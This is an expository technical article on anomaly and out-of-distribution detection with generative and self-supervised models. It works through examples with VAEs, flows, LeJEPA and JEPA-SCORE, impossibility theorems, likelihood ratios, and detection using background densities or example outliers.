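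A linear example shows how they differ. Let the normal data have two independent Gaussian coordinates with mean zero and standard deviations 1 and 0.1. A VAE with one latent coordinate z encodes x as a Gaussian with mean 0.995x₁ and standard deviation 0.1. Its decoder returns (0.995z, 0) plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 in each coordinate. Over the normal data, the codes have exactly a standard Gaussian distribution. The model's density equals the true density, and the bound is exact at every input.

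| Input | KL penalty | Squared reconstruction error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average normal input | 2.3 | 0.010 | −0.5 |
| (0, 5) | 1.8 | 25 | −1,249.5 |
| (6, 0) | 19.6 | 0.004 | −17.5 |

The second coordinate of (0, 5) is 50 standard deviations from normal, but the encoder ignores that coordinate, so the point gets the same code as (0, 0) and the lowest penalty any input can have. Le Lan and Dinh's swap requires a specially constructed map, whereas the natural encoder fails here because it discards information.

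Testing a group of inputs together doesn't help either. Suppose the outliers' first coordinate has the same distribution as in the normal data, and their second is centred at 5 instead of 0, with the same spread. Their KL divergence from the normal data is 1,250, which a smooth invertible map would preserve. This encoder reduces it to zero, so no test on the codes can detect the outliers, however many there are.

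Reconstruction error detects (0, 5) but misses (6, 0), which the decoder reproduces more accurately than the average normal input. The bound detects both because it combines the two kinds of evidence. But it is still a density score, and in Nalisnick and colleagues' tests, VAEs failed on house numbers as the flows did.

### Attempts to repair VAE scores

In 2020, Xiao, Yan and Amit proposed a score called likelihood regret. They adjust the encoder to fit a single test input, leave the decoder unchanged, and measure how much the bound improves. A large improvement means the original encoder gave the input a poor code, which they treat as a sign of an anomaly. In the linear example, the regret is zero for every input, including (0, 5), because the encoder already gives each one its best code. The method therefore depends on the encoder being less accurate on outliers than on inliers.

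In 2021, Havtorn and colleagues used VAEs with several layers of latent variables. The lower layers mostly encode details such as edges and textures, which outliers often share with inliers. The anomaly score compares the usual likelihood bound with a second bound, which infers only the upper layers from the input and generates the lower layers from them. If the second bound is much lower, the upper layers describe the input poorly.

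Jawahar and colleagues trained their model on simulated Large Hadron Collider collisions that established physics predicts, and tested it on simulated collisions from proposed theories of new particles. The encoder compresses each collision, described by four measurements for each of up to 39 particles, into 15 latent coordinates. Because the particles have no natural order, the reconstruction error compares each particle with its nearest counterpart. The loss weights the KL penalty by β and the reconstruction error by 1 − β.

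They compared the reconstruction error with two scores computed from the code: the KL penalty and the sum of (μᵢ/σᵢ)². All three did poorly with β = 10⁻⁶, which makes the target almost irrelevant. Reconstruction error worked best with β = 0.5 and the two code scores with β = 1, and at those settings all three performed about equally well.

The result for β = 1 is odd, because that setting removes reconstruction from the loss. The loss is then lowest when the encoder gives every event the same code, the target distribution. At that minimum, both code scores are constant and cannot be used to detect anomalies. The scores can work only because the trained network does not reach the minimum, and its loss is further above it for new kinds of events than for familiar ones.

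The team then inserted a flow between the sampled code and the decoder, so that the decoder could receive something more flexible than a Gaussian. This improved detection, still using reconstruction error as the score. With the best type of flow, the median detection rate across the simulated signals was 72% at a 1% false-alarm rate and 34% at 0.1%. They still applied the KL penalty to the Gaussian before the flow, so the flow was mathematically an extra part of the decoder. They also trained the flow in the standard way, which includes it in the penalty to tighten the bound on the density. This gave a better bound but a lower detection rate.

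Reconstruction also leaves the codes poorly determined. *Autoencoding Galaxy Spectra II* (Liang, Melchior and colleagues, 2023) compressed about 500,000 galaxy spectra into six numbers each, using an ordinary autoencoder with no target distribution, and then fitted a flow to the codes to find rare galaxies. To check the codes, the team artificially changed a galaxy's redshift, which stretches its spectrum without changing the type of galaxy. On average, the altered copy's code was 65% as far from the original's as a random galaxy's code was. A galaxy's rarity score therefore depended partly on its distance from Earth.

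This figure fell to 3.9% with two extra loss terms, which encourage similar codes for similar spectra and for altered copies of the same spectrum. The reconstruction loss barely changed, from 0.387 to 0.389, so it could not have been used to tell which codes were better. The least probable spectra under the new codes included pairs of galaxies, galaxies blended with foreground stars, and stars mislabelled as galaxies.

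### LeJEPA: agreement between views and a Gaussian target

Self-supervised models can drop the decoder and use agreement between altered copies of an input as their main training signal. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to predict the latent vector, or embedding, of one view of an input from that of another. The views might be two crops of a photograph. If agreement is the only objective, a model can satisfy it trivially by giving every input the same embedding, which is called collapse.

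Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, prevent collapse by pushing the embeddings towards a standard Gaussian. For each batch of training images, the method proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the embeddings of several views of each image, and penalise the distances between views of the same image.
2. Choose random directions and project the embeddings onto each one.
3. Penalise the difference between each set of projected values and a standard normal distribution.

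The third step uses the Epps–Pulley statistic. For N projected values y₁, …, y_N, it is

N ∫ | (1/N) Σ exp(i t yₙ) − exp(−t²/2) |² w(t) dt

where i is the imaginary unit, exp(−t²/2) is the value expected for a standard normal distribution, and w(t) is a weight that keeps the integral finite. If the model has collapsed and every yₙ is zero, the average inside the bars is 1 for all t. At t = 1 a normal distribution would give 0.61, so the statistic penalises the collapse. If the projections match in every direction, the embeddings follow the Gaussian exactly.

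Balestriero and LeCun chose this target because they prove it is best for later prediction tasks that are unknown at training time. Part of their argument concerns linear predictors with a penalty on large weights. The penalty shrinks the predictor's response most in directions where the embeddings vary little. Suppose two directions have variances of 1.9 and 0.1, and the penalty is 0.1 on the same scale. If a label depends on the second direction, the penalty halves the predicted effect. With both variances equal to 1, it would reduce the effect by only 9% in either direction. Equal variances are therefore the safest choice for an unknown task. Balestriero and LeCun also prove that the Gaussian is the unique optimum for predictors that average the labels of nearby points.

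These proofs concern only errors in predicting labels for inputs like the training data, so they don't imply that outliers will land in the Gaussian's tail.

The best target for prediction also depends on which tasks one considers. In *SPHERE-JEPA*, Nicollier, Dunitz and colleagues (2026) study the worst case over a different class of tasks and find that a uniform distribution on a sphere is optimal. That target would make the usual latent scores useless for detecting anomalies, because every embedding would have the same length and the same target density.

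### Short embeddings and ambiguous images

The embeddings of trained LeJEPA models also don't match their Gaussian target. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, tested the Gaussian penalty on batches of 256 embeddings with 64 coordinates. They confined each batch to a 48-dimensional subspace and adjusted the embeddings to minimise the penalty. The Epps–Pulley test, set to reject 5% of genuine Gaussian batches, accepted all of these batches. It also accepted 90% of batches confined to 32 dimensions. Using more random directions didn't help, but the test detected the 48-dimensional batches when the batch size was 1,024.

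Das and Chaudhari also find that the two parts of the loss conflict. If all views of an image have embeddings of the same length ρ, the penalty for disagreement is proportional to ρ²D, where D measures how much the views differ in direction. Suppose two images have D = 0.1 and D = 0.4, and the Gaussian target requires one embedding of length 15 and one of length 17. The sum of ρ²D is 118.9 if the image with more disagreement gets the shorter embedding, and 138.1 if it gets the longer one. Training therefore gives ambiguous images shorter embeddings, whereas in a standard Gaussian, length is independent of direction.

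The PolarReg penalty replaces the Gaussian one. It keeps the Gaussian's distribution of embedding lengths and a uniform distribution of directions, but lets length and direction depend on each other. A model trained with this penalty on ImageNet flagged images with short embeddings as anomalies. Its AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.95 for images such as galaxies, chest X-rays and retina scans, and 0.99 for photographs averaged over blocks of 8 by 8 pixels.

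Latent density is higher for shorter vectors, so it would have generally ranked these outliers as more typical than the normal data, with AUROCs between 0.05 and 0.20. The detector works because of how view agreement affects vector length, and the Gaussian target doesn't specify that effect.

The detector missed mild blur and changes in contrast. Training had applied these changes to the views and rewarded the encoder for ignoring them, so the encoder discards them, like the second coordinate in the linear example. Inliers, such as photographs of partly hidden ferrets, can also have short embeddings. A linear classifier on the embeddings was 76.7% accurate on all ImageNet validation images and 91.8% accurate on the 10% with the longest embeddings. Embedding length may therefore reflect how easy an image is to recognise as much as whether it is an anomaly.

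### JEPA-SCORE

Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Embeddings*, propose a score based on the encoder's derivatives instead of the embedding's position. A high-dimensional Gaussian is close to a uniform distribution on a sphere, so they treat the latent density as constant and keep only a counterpart of a flow's volume term. An encoder with fewer outputs than inputs has no determinant, so they use the singular values σₖ of its matrix of derivatives J(x), which measure how much the encoder stretches small changes in different directions:

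JEPA-SCORE(x) = Σ log σₖ(J(x))

A low score marks a possible outlier. When the JEPA loss is at its minimum, the score provably recovers the density of the original images, before the views are made.

When several inputs share an embedding, however, the Gaussian target constrains only their combined contribution. Balestriero and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder could then stretch space more around some of these inputs than others. View agreement reduces this problem if the only inputs that share an embedding are views of the same image. But an encoder can also give unrelated inputs the same embedding. If z = x₁, the Jacobian's only singular value is 1 everywhere, so (0, 0), (0, 5) and (6, 0) all have a JEPA-SCORE of zero.

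Treating the latent density as constant also discards real differences in density between inputs. Suppose the normal data already follow a standard Gaussian with 512 coordinates. An encoder that leaves them unchanged matches the target exactly and gives every input a score of zero, but the true log-density of these inputs has a standard deviation of 16.

Balestriero and colleagues tested the score on artificial mixtures of Gaussians with 64 to 512 dimensions. Its correlation with the true log-density ranged from 0.64 to 0.94. More training samples usually raised the correlation, but in 256 dimensions it fell from 0.83 with 1,024 samples to 0.69 with 2,048.

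To test outliers, they scored 5,000 samples from each of several datasets, including ImageNet, two variants of it, handwritten digits and galaxy images. They used existing models such as DINOv2 and I-JEPA, which have no explicit Gaussian penalty. Galaxy images scored much lower than ImageNet images, and both digits and galaxies scored lower under models with more pretraining data. They plot the score distributions but give no AUROCs or false-alarm rates. Scores also varied widely among inliers. In one ImageNet bird class, flying birds had high scores and perched birds had low ones.

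A JEPA-SCORE from a pretrained model measures rarity in that model's pretraining data. Park and Um (2026), in *Beyond Generative Priors*, used DINOv2 to find the 25 lowest-scoring images in CIFAR-10. Birds made up 60% of them and planes 24%, including many ostriches and stealth aircraft. Ostriches and stealth aircraft are unusual in web photographs, but a developer who trains on CIFAR-10 may well count them as normal. The score takes a lot of computation, so Park and Um approximate it with about ten of the largest singular values.

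In *LeCellModel*, Karin, Bakulin and Yosef (2026) avoid the mismatch by training a small JEPA on the single-cell gene activity data they want to search. They interpret the score only as relative typicality within a cell type, because such data violate several of the theorem's assumptions. They report that the score identified, without labels, the 1% to 10% of blood cells that had been exposed to an immune signalling protein. They argue that a rare group has little influence on a penalty averaged over a whole batch, so training does less to match that group to the Gaussian. This would explain how the score finds rare cells in the training data, but the explanation doesn't apply to outliers absent from those data.

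### When the target determines the latent norm

View agreement can remove the freedom behind Le Lan and Dinh's swap. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, assume that N hidden factors s, such as an object's position and the lighting, produce each input through an unknown function g. The factors are independent standard Gaussians, and the second view has factors

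s′ = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh standard Gaussian noise and ρ is between 0 and 1. Let h(s) = f(g(s)) be the embedding that encoder f gives to the input with factors s. If h(s) follows the standard Gaussian exactly and the views agree as closely as possible, they prove that h(s) = Qs, where Q is a rotation or reflection.

The proof splits each coordinate of h into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, which contribute shares w₁, w₂, w₃, … of its variance. The correlation between the two views is then

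w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

With ρ = 0.9, a linear function has a correlation of 0.9. A function that is half linear and half cubic has a correlation of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.729, or about 0.81. Any nonlinearity therefore reduces agreement. Among linear maps, only rotations and reflections preserve the Gaussian. The swap is nonlinear, so it can't be optimal.

Every optimal encoder therefore gives an input the same latent norm, equal to the length of its hidden factors. The latent density is then fixed too, though a test that examines individual coordinates could still change with the rotation. The result requires several assumptions:

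- The hidden factors are independent Gaussians, and every input's views differ by noise of the same size.
- The input preserves all the information about the factors.
- The embedding has exactly as many coordinates as there are factors.
- The embeddings match the Gaussian exactly, and the agreement between views is the best possible.

Klindt and colleagues confirmed the result on artificial data. They used R², which is 1 for perfect prediction, to measure how well a linear function of the embedding predicts the factors. R² exceeded 0.999 with up to 2,048 factors. It fell to 0.66 with 4,096 factors, but increasing the batch size from 256 to 1,024 restored it to 0.999.

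Results worsened when the assumptions were broken. When there were eight factors and the embedding had fewer coordinates, the encoder kept some factors and lost the rest, which is again the problem of discarded directions. On images of a robot arm with two joints, R² reached 0.95 when the joint angles followed the Gaussian model, but never exceeded 0.5 when the angles came from the arm's actual movements. Das and Chaudhari's results suggest that photographs also violate the noise assumption, because the views of some images disagree much more than the views of others.

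Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among factors with independent additive noise, only Gaussian ones guarantee linear recovery. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to factors on curved spaces. For example, a camera's viewing direction is a point on a sphere, and the angles of two freely turning joints form a torus, the surface of a ring. The main condition is that the hidden coordinates change more slowly between views than any nonlinear function of them. Factors distributed uniformly on a sphere meet the conditions, provided the target is the same uniform distribution. The table shows R² for each combination of factors and target.

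| Hidden factors | Gaussian target | Spherical target | Torus target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian position | 0.995 | 0.909 | 0.606 |
| Viewing direction | 0.669 | 0.998 | 0.921 |
| Two joint angles | 0.493 | 0.737 | 0.996 |

The matching target always gave the best recovery, but the figure of 0.996 is the average of only the five successful runs out of ten. The other five averaged 0.60. So a developer who doesn't know the shape of the hidden factors can't assume that a Gaussian target will recover them.

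When training is only nearly perfect, the guarantee is also weaker than in the exact theorem. The swap in the two-dimensional Gaussian moved only 0.08% of the probability, and with ρ = 0.9 it would raise the view-agreement loss less than 1% above its minimum of 0.4. Klindt and colleagues prove that if this loss is close to its minimum and the variances are nearly equal, the embedding is close to a rotation or reflection of the factors. But their bound applies to the average error over normal data, so a few inputs could still be mapped far from their correct positions.

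The theorem does not cover inputs that no combination of the hidden factors could produce, which may include most anomalies. Suppose all normal inputs lie on the horizontal axis, at (s, 0). The encoders z = x₁ and z = x₁ + 2x₂ both satisfy all the theorem's assumptions and map each normal input to s. But the first maps the outlier (0, 5) to 0, the centre of the Gaussian, while the second maps it to 10, far into the tail.

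## Assumptions that would support a guarantee

Two encoders can give identical outputs on every normal input but different outputs on an outlier, so guaranteeing a detection rate requires some assumption about the outliers. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no anomaly score removes this requirement.

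### No score beats chance against every outlier distribution

Let P be the distribution of inliers, and let φ be any score computed from a single input. If different inputs can have the same score, then some distribution Q, different from P, produces the same distribution of scores as P. If the outliers follow Q, every threshold flags the same share of outliers as inliers, so the AUROC is 0.5, even when φ is built from the exact P rather than an estimate.

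The proof moves probability among inputs that have the same score. For each score, it multiplies the probability of some set A of those inputs by a factor λ between 0 and 1, then rescales the probability of all inputs with that score so that their total is unchanged. For example, if the score is the latent norm in two dimensions, inputs with the same score lie on a circle. If A is the upper half of each circle and λ is 1/3, the upper half ends up with 25% of the probability instead of 50%, but the norm has the same distribution as before.

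Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath give a more extreme example. They draw points from a two-dimensional standard Gaussian and flip the sign of the second coordinate whenever the two coordinates have opposite signs. This leaves half of the plane empty, but neither the density score nor the typicality score can detect the change, because each point is still the same distance from the centre.

The theorem fixes the map and the score and varies the outliers, whereas Le Lan and Dinh's swap fixes the outlier and varies the map. The theorem also covers detectors that examine the whole latent vector, such as Signal in the Noise, because they reduce it to one number. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends the result to several outlier distributions that all produce the same scores as the inliers, so the score can't be used to distinguish the outlier distributions from one another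 either.

For any single threshold, an even simpler choice of Q makes the detection rate zero. Q can consist of draws from P that the detector accepts. Excluding these draws as ordinary inputs that nobody would want to flag already restricts which outliers count, and the main disagreement in this literature is about one such restriction.

### Do inliers and outliers overlap?

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs it can produce. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath think it reasonable to assume that CIFAR-10 and SVHN have separate supports, since nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution even with infinitely many samples. Under that assumption, the true density of CIFAR-10 is zero at every house number, so a perfect density score has an AUROC of 1. The well-known failures must then come from estimation error. The entropy explanation can't apply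 to a perfect model, because the KL divergence of SVHN from CIFAR-10 would be infinite.

The error needn't be large. Suppose there are a million equally likely normal images and 10,000 possible outliers. A model that moves slightly more than 1% of the probability from the normal images to the outliers makes each outlier more probable than each normal image. Its average loss on normal images rises only from 13.82 to 13.83. With 100 possible outliers, the same effect requires a rise of only about 0.0001. Such a model would generate good images almost every time, and its test likelihood would not reveal the problem.

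They argue against overlapping supports partly because overlap would mean that no detector can be perfect and that a wrong model can detect outliers better than the right one. They demonstrated the second point by treating a pretrained Glow as the true distribution and training a smaller Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The smaller model fitted worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but its AUROC against celebrity faces was 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the true density.

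In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) take the same phenomenon as a reason to distrust density scores altogether. In their example, inliers follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and outliers a Gaussian with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The exact inlier density gives an AUROC of 0.855. A model whose mean is far below zero fits the inliers badly but reaches 0.921, the best possible, because it ranks larger values as more anomalous. Similarly, when they modeled ImageNet features from a classifier with a Gaussian mixture, replacing the estimated covariances with increasingly crude ones made the fit worse but steadily improved detection.

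Le Lan and Dinh reply that any Gaussian noise on either dataset, however slight, makes its density positive everywhere, so the supports overlap. Suppose, though, that inliers lie between 0 and 1, outliers lie between 2 and 3, and both carry noise with standard deviation 0.01. The inlier density at 2 is positive but less than e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, so a density score in these coordinates still separates the two groups almost perfectly. But the noise removes protection against a change of coordinates. An invertible map can never give positive density to a point outside the support, but once the density is positive everywhere, some invertible map reverses the ranking of inliers and outliers.

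Separate supports also conflict with an exact Gaussian target. Suppose the outliers occupy a region with some volume that contains no inliers. A continuous invertible map between spaces of equal dimension sends this region to another with volume, and a Gaussian gives every such region positive probability. If the latent vectors of inliers followed the target exactly, some inliers would have to come from the region that contains none. So a flow can't match its target exactly when such a region exists, and what it does there depends on its errors.

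Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath acknowledge that nobody can test whether two image distributions have separate supports. Their estimation-error account is plausible, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the supports are separate.

### What a detector can learn from separate supports

Even if the supports are separate, a detector has to find the boundary from a finite sample of inliers. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that this is impossible in general. One of their proofs uses problems in which the correct rule accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. A finite sample leaves infinitely many numbers unseen, and any of them could be the anomaly. If 10% of inputs are outliers, accepting everything is wrong 10% of the time, and no learning rule can guarantee an error rate below 9% for every pair of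 distributions with separate supports.

Further assumptions make detection learnable. The table distinguishes cases where detection succeeds given enough data from cases where one can also calculate in advance how much data is enough.

| Assumption added to separate supports | Succeeds with enough data | Amount of data known in advance |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A known minimum gap between the supports | Yes | If the inliers' support has a known maximum diameter |
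| A known limit on how sharply the inlier or outlier density varies | Yes | If the inliers' support has a known maximum diameter |
| Inliers occupy a convex region | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| Inliers occupy a convex region and have a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

With a known gap τ, the detector accepts everything within τ of a training input, so it never accepts an outlier. It raises fewer false alarms as the balls of radius τ around the training inputs cover more of the inliers. But the number of balls needed can grow rapidly with dimension. With τ = 0.25, covering a unit square takes at least six balls, and covering a ten-dimensional unit cube takes more than 400,000.

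Limiting how sharply the inlier density can change creates something like a gap between inliers and outliers. If the density can't change by more than 2 per unit of distance, and it is zero wherever outliers occur, then it is at most 0.2 within 0.1 of an outlier. Any point with a density above 0.2 is more than 0.1 from every outlier, so it is safe to accept. For a convex region, the detector accepts everything between its training inputs. This fails if most inliers lie exactly on the edge of a disc, because the shape spanned by a finite sample touches the edge at only a few points.

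Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because benchmark data have properties like these. The 2026 paper *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* connects detection to the older question of how to learn a category from positive examples alone. Natarajan, who began work on that question in 1987, made a conjecture about when a learner restricted to a fixed set of rules can succeed, and the paper disproves it.

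However, all the distances and limits in the table are specific to the coordinates used. A gap of 0.25 in pixel values may be much wider or narrower in latent space.

### Dividing by a background density

A background distribution is an explicit assumption about how anomalies, or inputs in general, are distributed. If its density is b, the score is the ratio p(x)/b(x), and a low value marks an anomaly. An invertible map leaves this ratio unchanged because the volume factors cancel, as they do in the KL divergence.

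The two laboratory technicians can use this to settle their disagreement. The logarithm of a normal reading follows a standard Gaussian, so taking logarithms is a perfect flow to a Gaussian target. Suppose the background is a wider Gaussian on the log scale, with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.

| Quantity | Reading 0.05 | Reading 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Inlier density, log scale | 0.0045 | 0.080 |
| Inlier density, original scale | 0.090 | 0.013 |
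| Background density, log scale | 0.065 | 0.134 |
| Background density, original scale | 1.30 | 0.022 |
| Ratio, either scale | 0.069 | 0.60 |

The inlier density ranks the two readings in opposite orders on the two scales, but the ratio ranks 0.05 as more anomalous on both. The swap can't distort this score either, provided the map transforms the background along with the inliers.

If b is not the true distribution of outliers, the technicians will agree on a wrong answer. Suppose the disease raises the concentration, so that the logarithms of unhealthy readings follow a Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. With that background, the ratio is about 2,960 for the reading of 0.05 and 0.21 for the reading of 6, so now 6 is the more anomalous. If b is the true distribution of outliers, a classical theorem by Neyman and Pearson guarantees that no other score has a higher detection rate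 at any false-alarm rate.

### The contamination model

Huber's contamination model explains where the ratio comes from. A fraction ε of inputs are anomalies with density q, and the rest are normal with density p. Bayes' rule gives

P(anomaly | x) = εq(x) / [(1 − ε)p(x) + εq(x)]

which depends on the densities only through p(x)/q(x), so it is the same in all coordinates. In the example with raised concentrations, if 1% of samples are unhealthy, a reading of 6 has a 4.7% chance of coming from an unhealthy patient.

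If q is constant, ranking inputs by this probability is the same as ranking by p alone. Plain density scoring therefore amounts to assuming that anomalies are spread evenly over the chosen coordinates, an interpretation that Le Lan and Dinh trace to Bishop's 1994 paper. In a review for appliedAI TransferLab, Abu Zaid states the usual justification for density scoring less strictly: anomalies are rare, overlap little with normal data and are not too concentrated in one place.

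Images whose pixel values are uniformly distributed are random noise. Density scores detect such noise perfectly, but images of house numbers look nothing like it.

A score that uses only the latent density assumes that anomalies are spread evenly over latent space. Their assumed density in input space is then proportional to |det J(x)|, so it depends on the map that training happened to find. For the two clusters centred at −5 and 5, this means assuming that anomalies are about 170,000 times less common per unit length in the middle of the gap than at the centre of a cluster, which few developers would choose to assume.

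One might hope to learn q from unlabelled data that arrive after deployment. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves a limit on this. A new cluster in the incoming data could consist of outliers, or it could mean that normal data have changed, and without labels the two situations can look identical. If a method must keep its false-alarm rate at α in both, and a fraction π of incoming data is contaminated, the worst-case ceiling on the detection power it can retain is

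α / [π + α(1 − π)]

With α = 5% and π = 10%, the ceiling is about 34%. Avoiding this ceiling requires labels or an assumption that distinguishes the two situations.

### Backgrounds from noisy copies and file compression

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) tried to recognise DNA from unknown bacteria. Their density model had an AUROC of only 0.626, and they found that its output depended heavily on how many of a sequence's letters were G or C. Related bacteria tend to have similar counts, but the count is little help in identifying a sequence's species.

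To correct for it, they train a second model of the same design on corrupted copies of the training data, typically replacing 10% to 20% of the letters at random. Corruption destroys the meaningful patterns but leaves the overall composition largely intact. Dividing the first model's density by the second's should cancel the part both models capture. This assumes that an input splits into independent background and meaningful parts, and that both models describe the background equally well.

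| Inliers | Outliers | Density | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria known before 2011 | Bacteria discovered after 2016 | 0.626 | 0.755 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.095 | 0.931 |

The improvement on images is large. The gain on the bacteria was smaller, but the false-alarm rate at an 80% detection rate still fell from 66% to 47%. However, Ren and colleagues used other outliers to choose the amount of corruption: bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, letters for the clothing images, and grey versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs. They also report that simulated outliers can be used for this choice.

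Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, get a background without training a second model. If a lossless compressor such as PNG needs L(x) bits per dimension for an image x, one can treat it as a general-purpose model that gives x a probability of 2 to the power −L(x), with L(x) counted over the whole image. Their anomaly score, in bits per dimension, is

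S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A high score means that the trained model encodes an image poorly relative to the compressor. The Glow model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 uses 1.075 fewer bits per dimension for images of house numbers than for CIFAR-10 test images. The correction reverses this average ranking only if the compressor's reduction for house numbers is larger than that.

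In Serrà and colleagues' tests with Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it usually did. The AUROC rose from 0.083 to 0.950 against SVHN and from 0.621 to 0.863 against CelebA. Against CIFAR-100 it rose from 0.582 to 0.736, but some of that apparent detection arose because the team compared outliers with the images used to train the model. By the same measure, held-out CIFAR-10 images scored 0.618, where 0.5 would be ideal.

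### When the background doesn't fit

Bomatter and colleagues repeated the complexity correction in an appendix to Signal in the Noise, using PNG and a continuous flow. They included models trained on SVHN and CelebA, which the original paper on the correction had not tested.

| Trained on | Tested against | Data density | Complexity correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.782 |
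| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.615 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.884 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.077 |

The correction helped the model trained on CIFAR-10 and harmed the other two in every case. Serrà and colleagues expected a trained model to beat the compressor by more on its own kind of data than on anything else. Instead, when a face was paired with a house number, the model trained on faces saved more bits relative to PNG on the house number in about 92% of pairs (an AUROC of 0.077). A better compressor might help, since results were slightly better with stronger compressors in the original tests. But a developer with only faces to train on would have no way to see the problem.

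Likelihood ratios can do similar damage. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compares the likelihood ratio and the complexity correction on a variational autoencoder trained on FashionMNIST. With MNIST as the outliers, the likelihood ratio raised the AUROC from 0.165 to 0.864, and the complexity correction raised it to 0.932. But the likelihood ratio lowered the AUROC on SVHN from 0.998 to 0.546, and the complexity correction lowered it on random noise from 1.000 to 0.490. Scoring by plain density amounts to assuming that outliers look like noise, so replacing that assumption worsened detection of noise, the case it fitted best.

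The invariance of the ratio doesn't protect against any of this. It also requires the background to undergo the same transformation as the data. If one encrypts an image and compresses the result as a PNG, the file barely shrinks, so the compressor no longer represents the same background.

### Limiting how far the map can stretch

A developer could instead restrict the map. Suppose f never stretches or shrinks any distance by more than a factor L. In D dimensions its volume factor then lies between L to the power −D and L to the power D, so the difference in log-density between two points can change by at most

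2D log L

If an outlier's log density in the original coordinates is lower than an inlier's by more than this limit, it is also lower in the new coordinates. In two dimensions with L = 1.1, the limit is 0.38, too small to reverse the gap of 4.5 between (0, 0) and (3, 0). With 3,072 coordinates and the same L, the limit is 586, more than twice the gap of 264 between a typical latent vector and one of length 60.

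If the map shrinks distances by at most a factor of L, an outlier at least τ from every inlier will be at least τ/L from every inlier's latent vector, whatever the number of dimensions. This supports a detector that measures the distance to known inliers, but it doesn't place the outlier in the tail of the target distribution. Under much stronger assumptions, paired views can determine the latent norm, but only for inputs that the hidden factors can produce.

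### Choosing regions in advance

A developer can avoid using densities by deciding in advance which regions to flag. With clusters at −5 and 5, the developer might flag everything between −2 and 2. That region holds 0.135% of the inliers, so the false-alarm rate is 0.135% in any coordinates. The map to a standard Gaussian sends the region to the interval from about −0.0017 to 0.0017, and the developer flags latent values in that interval even though the Gaussian's density is highest there.

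If all the outliers lie in the chosen region, the detection rate is 100%. The false-alarm rate is easy to check with held-out inliers. If the region was chosen beforehand and none of 10,000 held-out inliers lands in it, one can be 95% confident that it contains less than about 0.03% of all inliers. But the detection guarantee depends entirely on knowing where outliers occur. A fine grid also soon becomes useless in high dimensions. Dividing each of 20 coordinates into ten intervals gives 10²⁰ regions, and nearly all of them contain no data, whether or not they are anomalous.

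### Using examples of anomalies

Example outliers provide the most direct evidence about detection, and no amount of normal data could establish a detection rate. If a detector flags 900 of 1,000 randomly chosen held-out outliers, its detection rate for the population they were drawn from is probably between 88% and 92%.

Training a density model on examples of anomalies can also help it detect them, as Kirichenko and colleagues found with RealNVP. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath did the same with PixelCNN++, training it to give high density to FashionMNIST and low density to MNIST. The AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of held-out FashionMNIST images fell only from −1,550 to −1,562.

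The guarantee extends only to outliers from the same population as the example outliers used in training. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as outliers but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which resemble the normal classes more. In another test, they chose the 32 feature directions that best separated ImageNet from one set of outliers. This improved detection of that set but worsened detection of two others.

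Training a CIFAR-10 classifier to give uncertain predictions on outliers also lowered its accuracy on altered versions of its normal images by more than ten percentage points. Li and colleagues recommend an extra class for outliers only when the training examples represent the outliers the detector will encounter. They point out that in autonomous driving, the unexpected input may be different each time.
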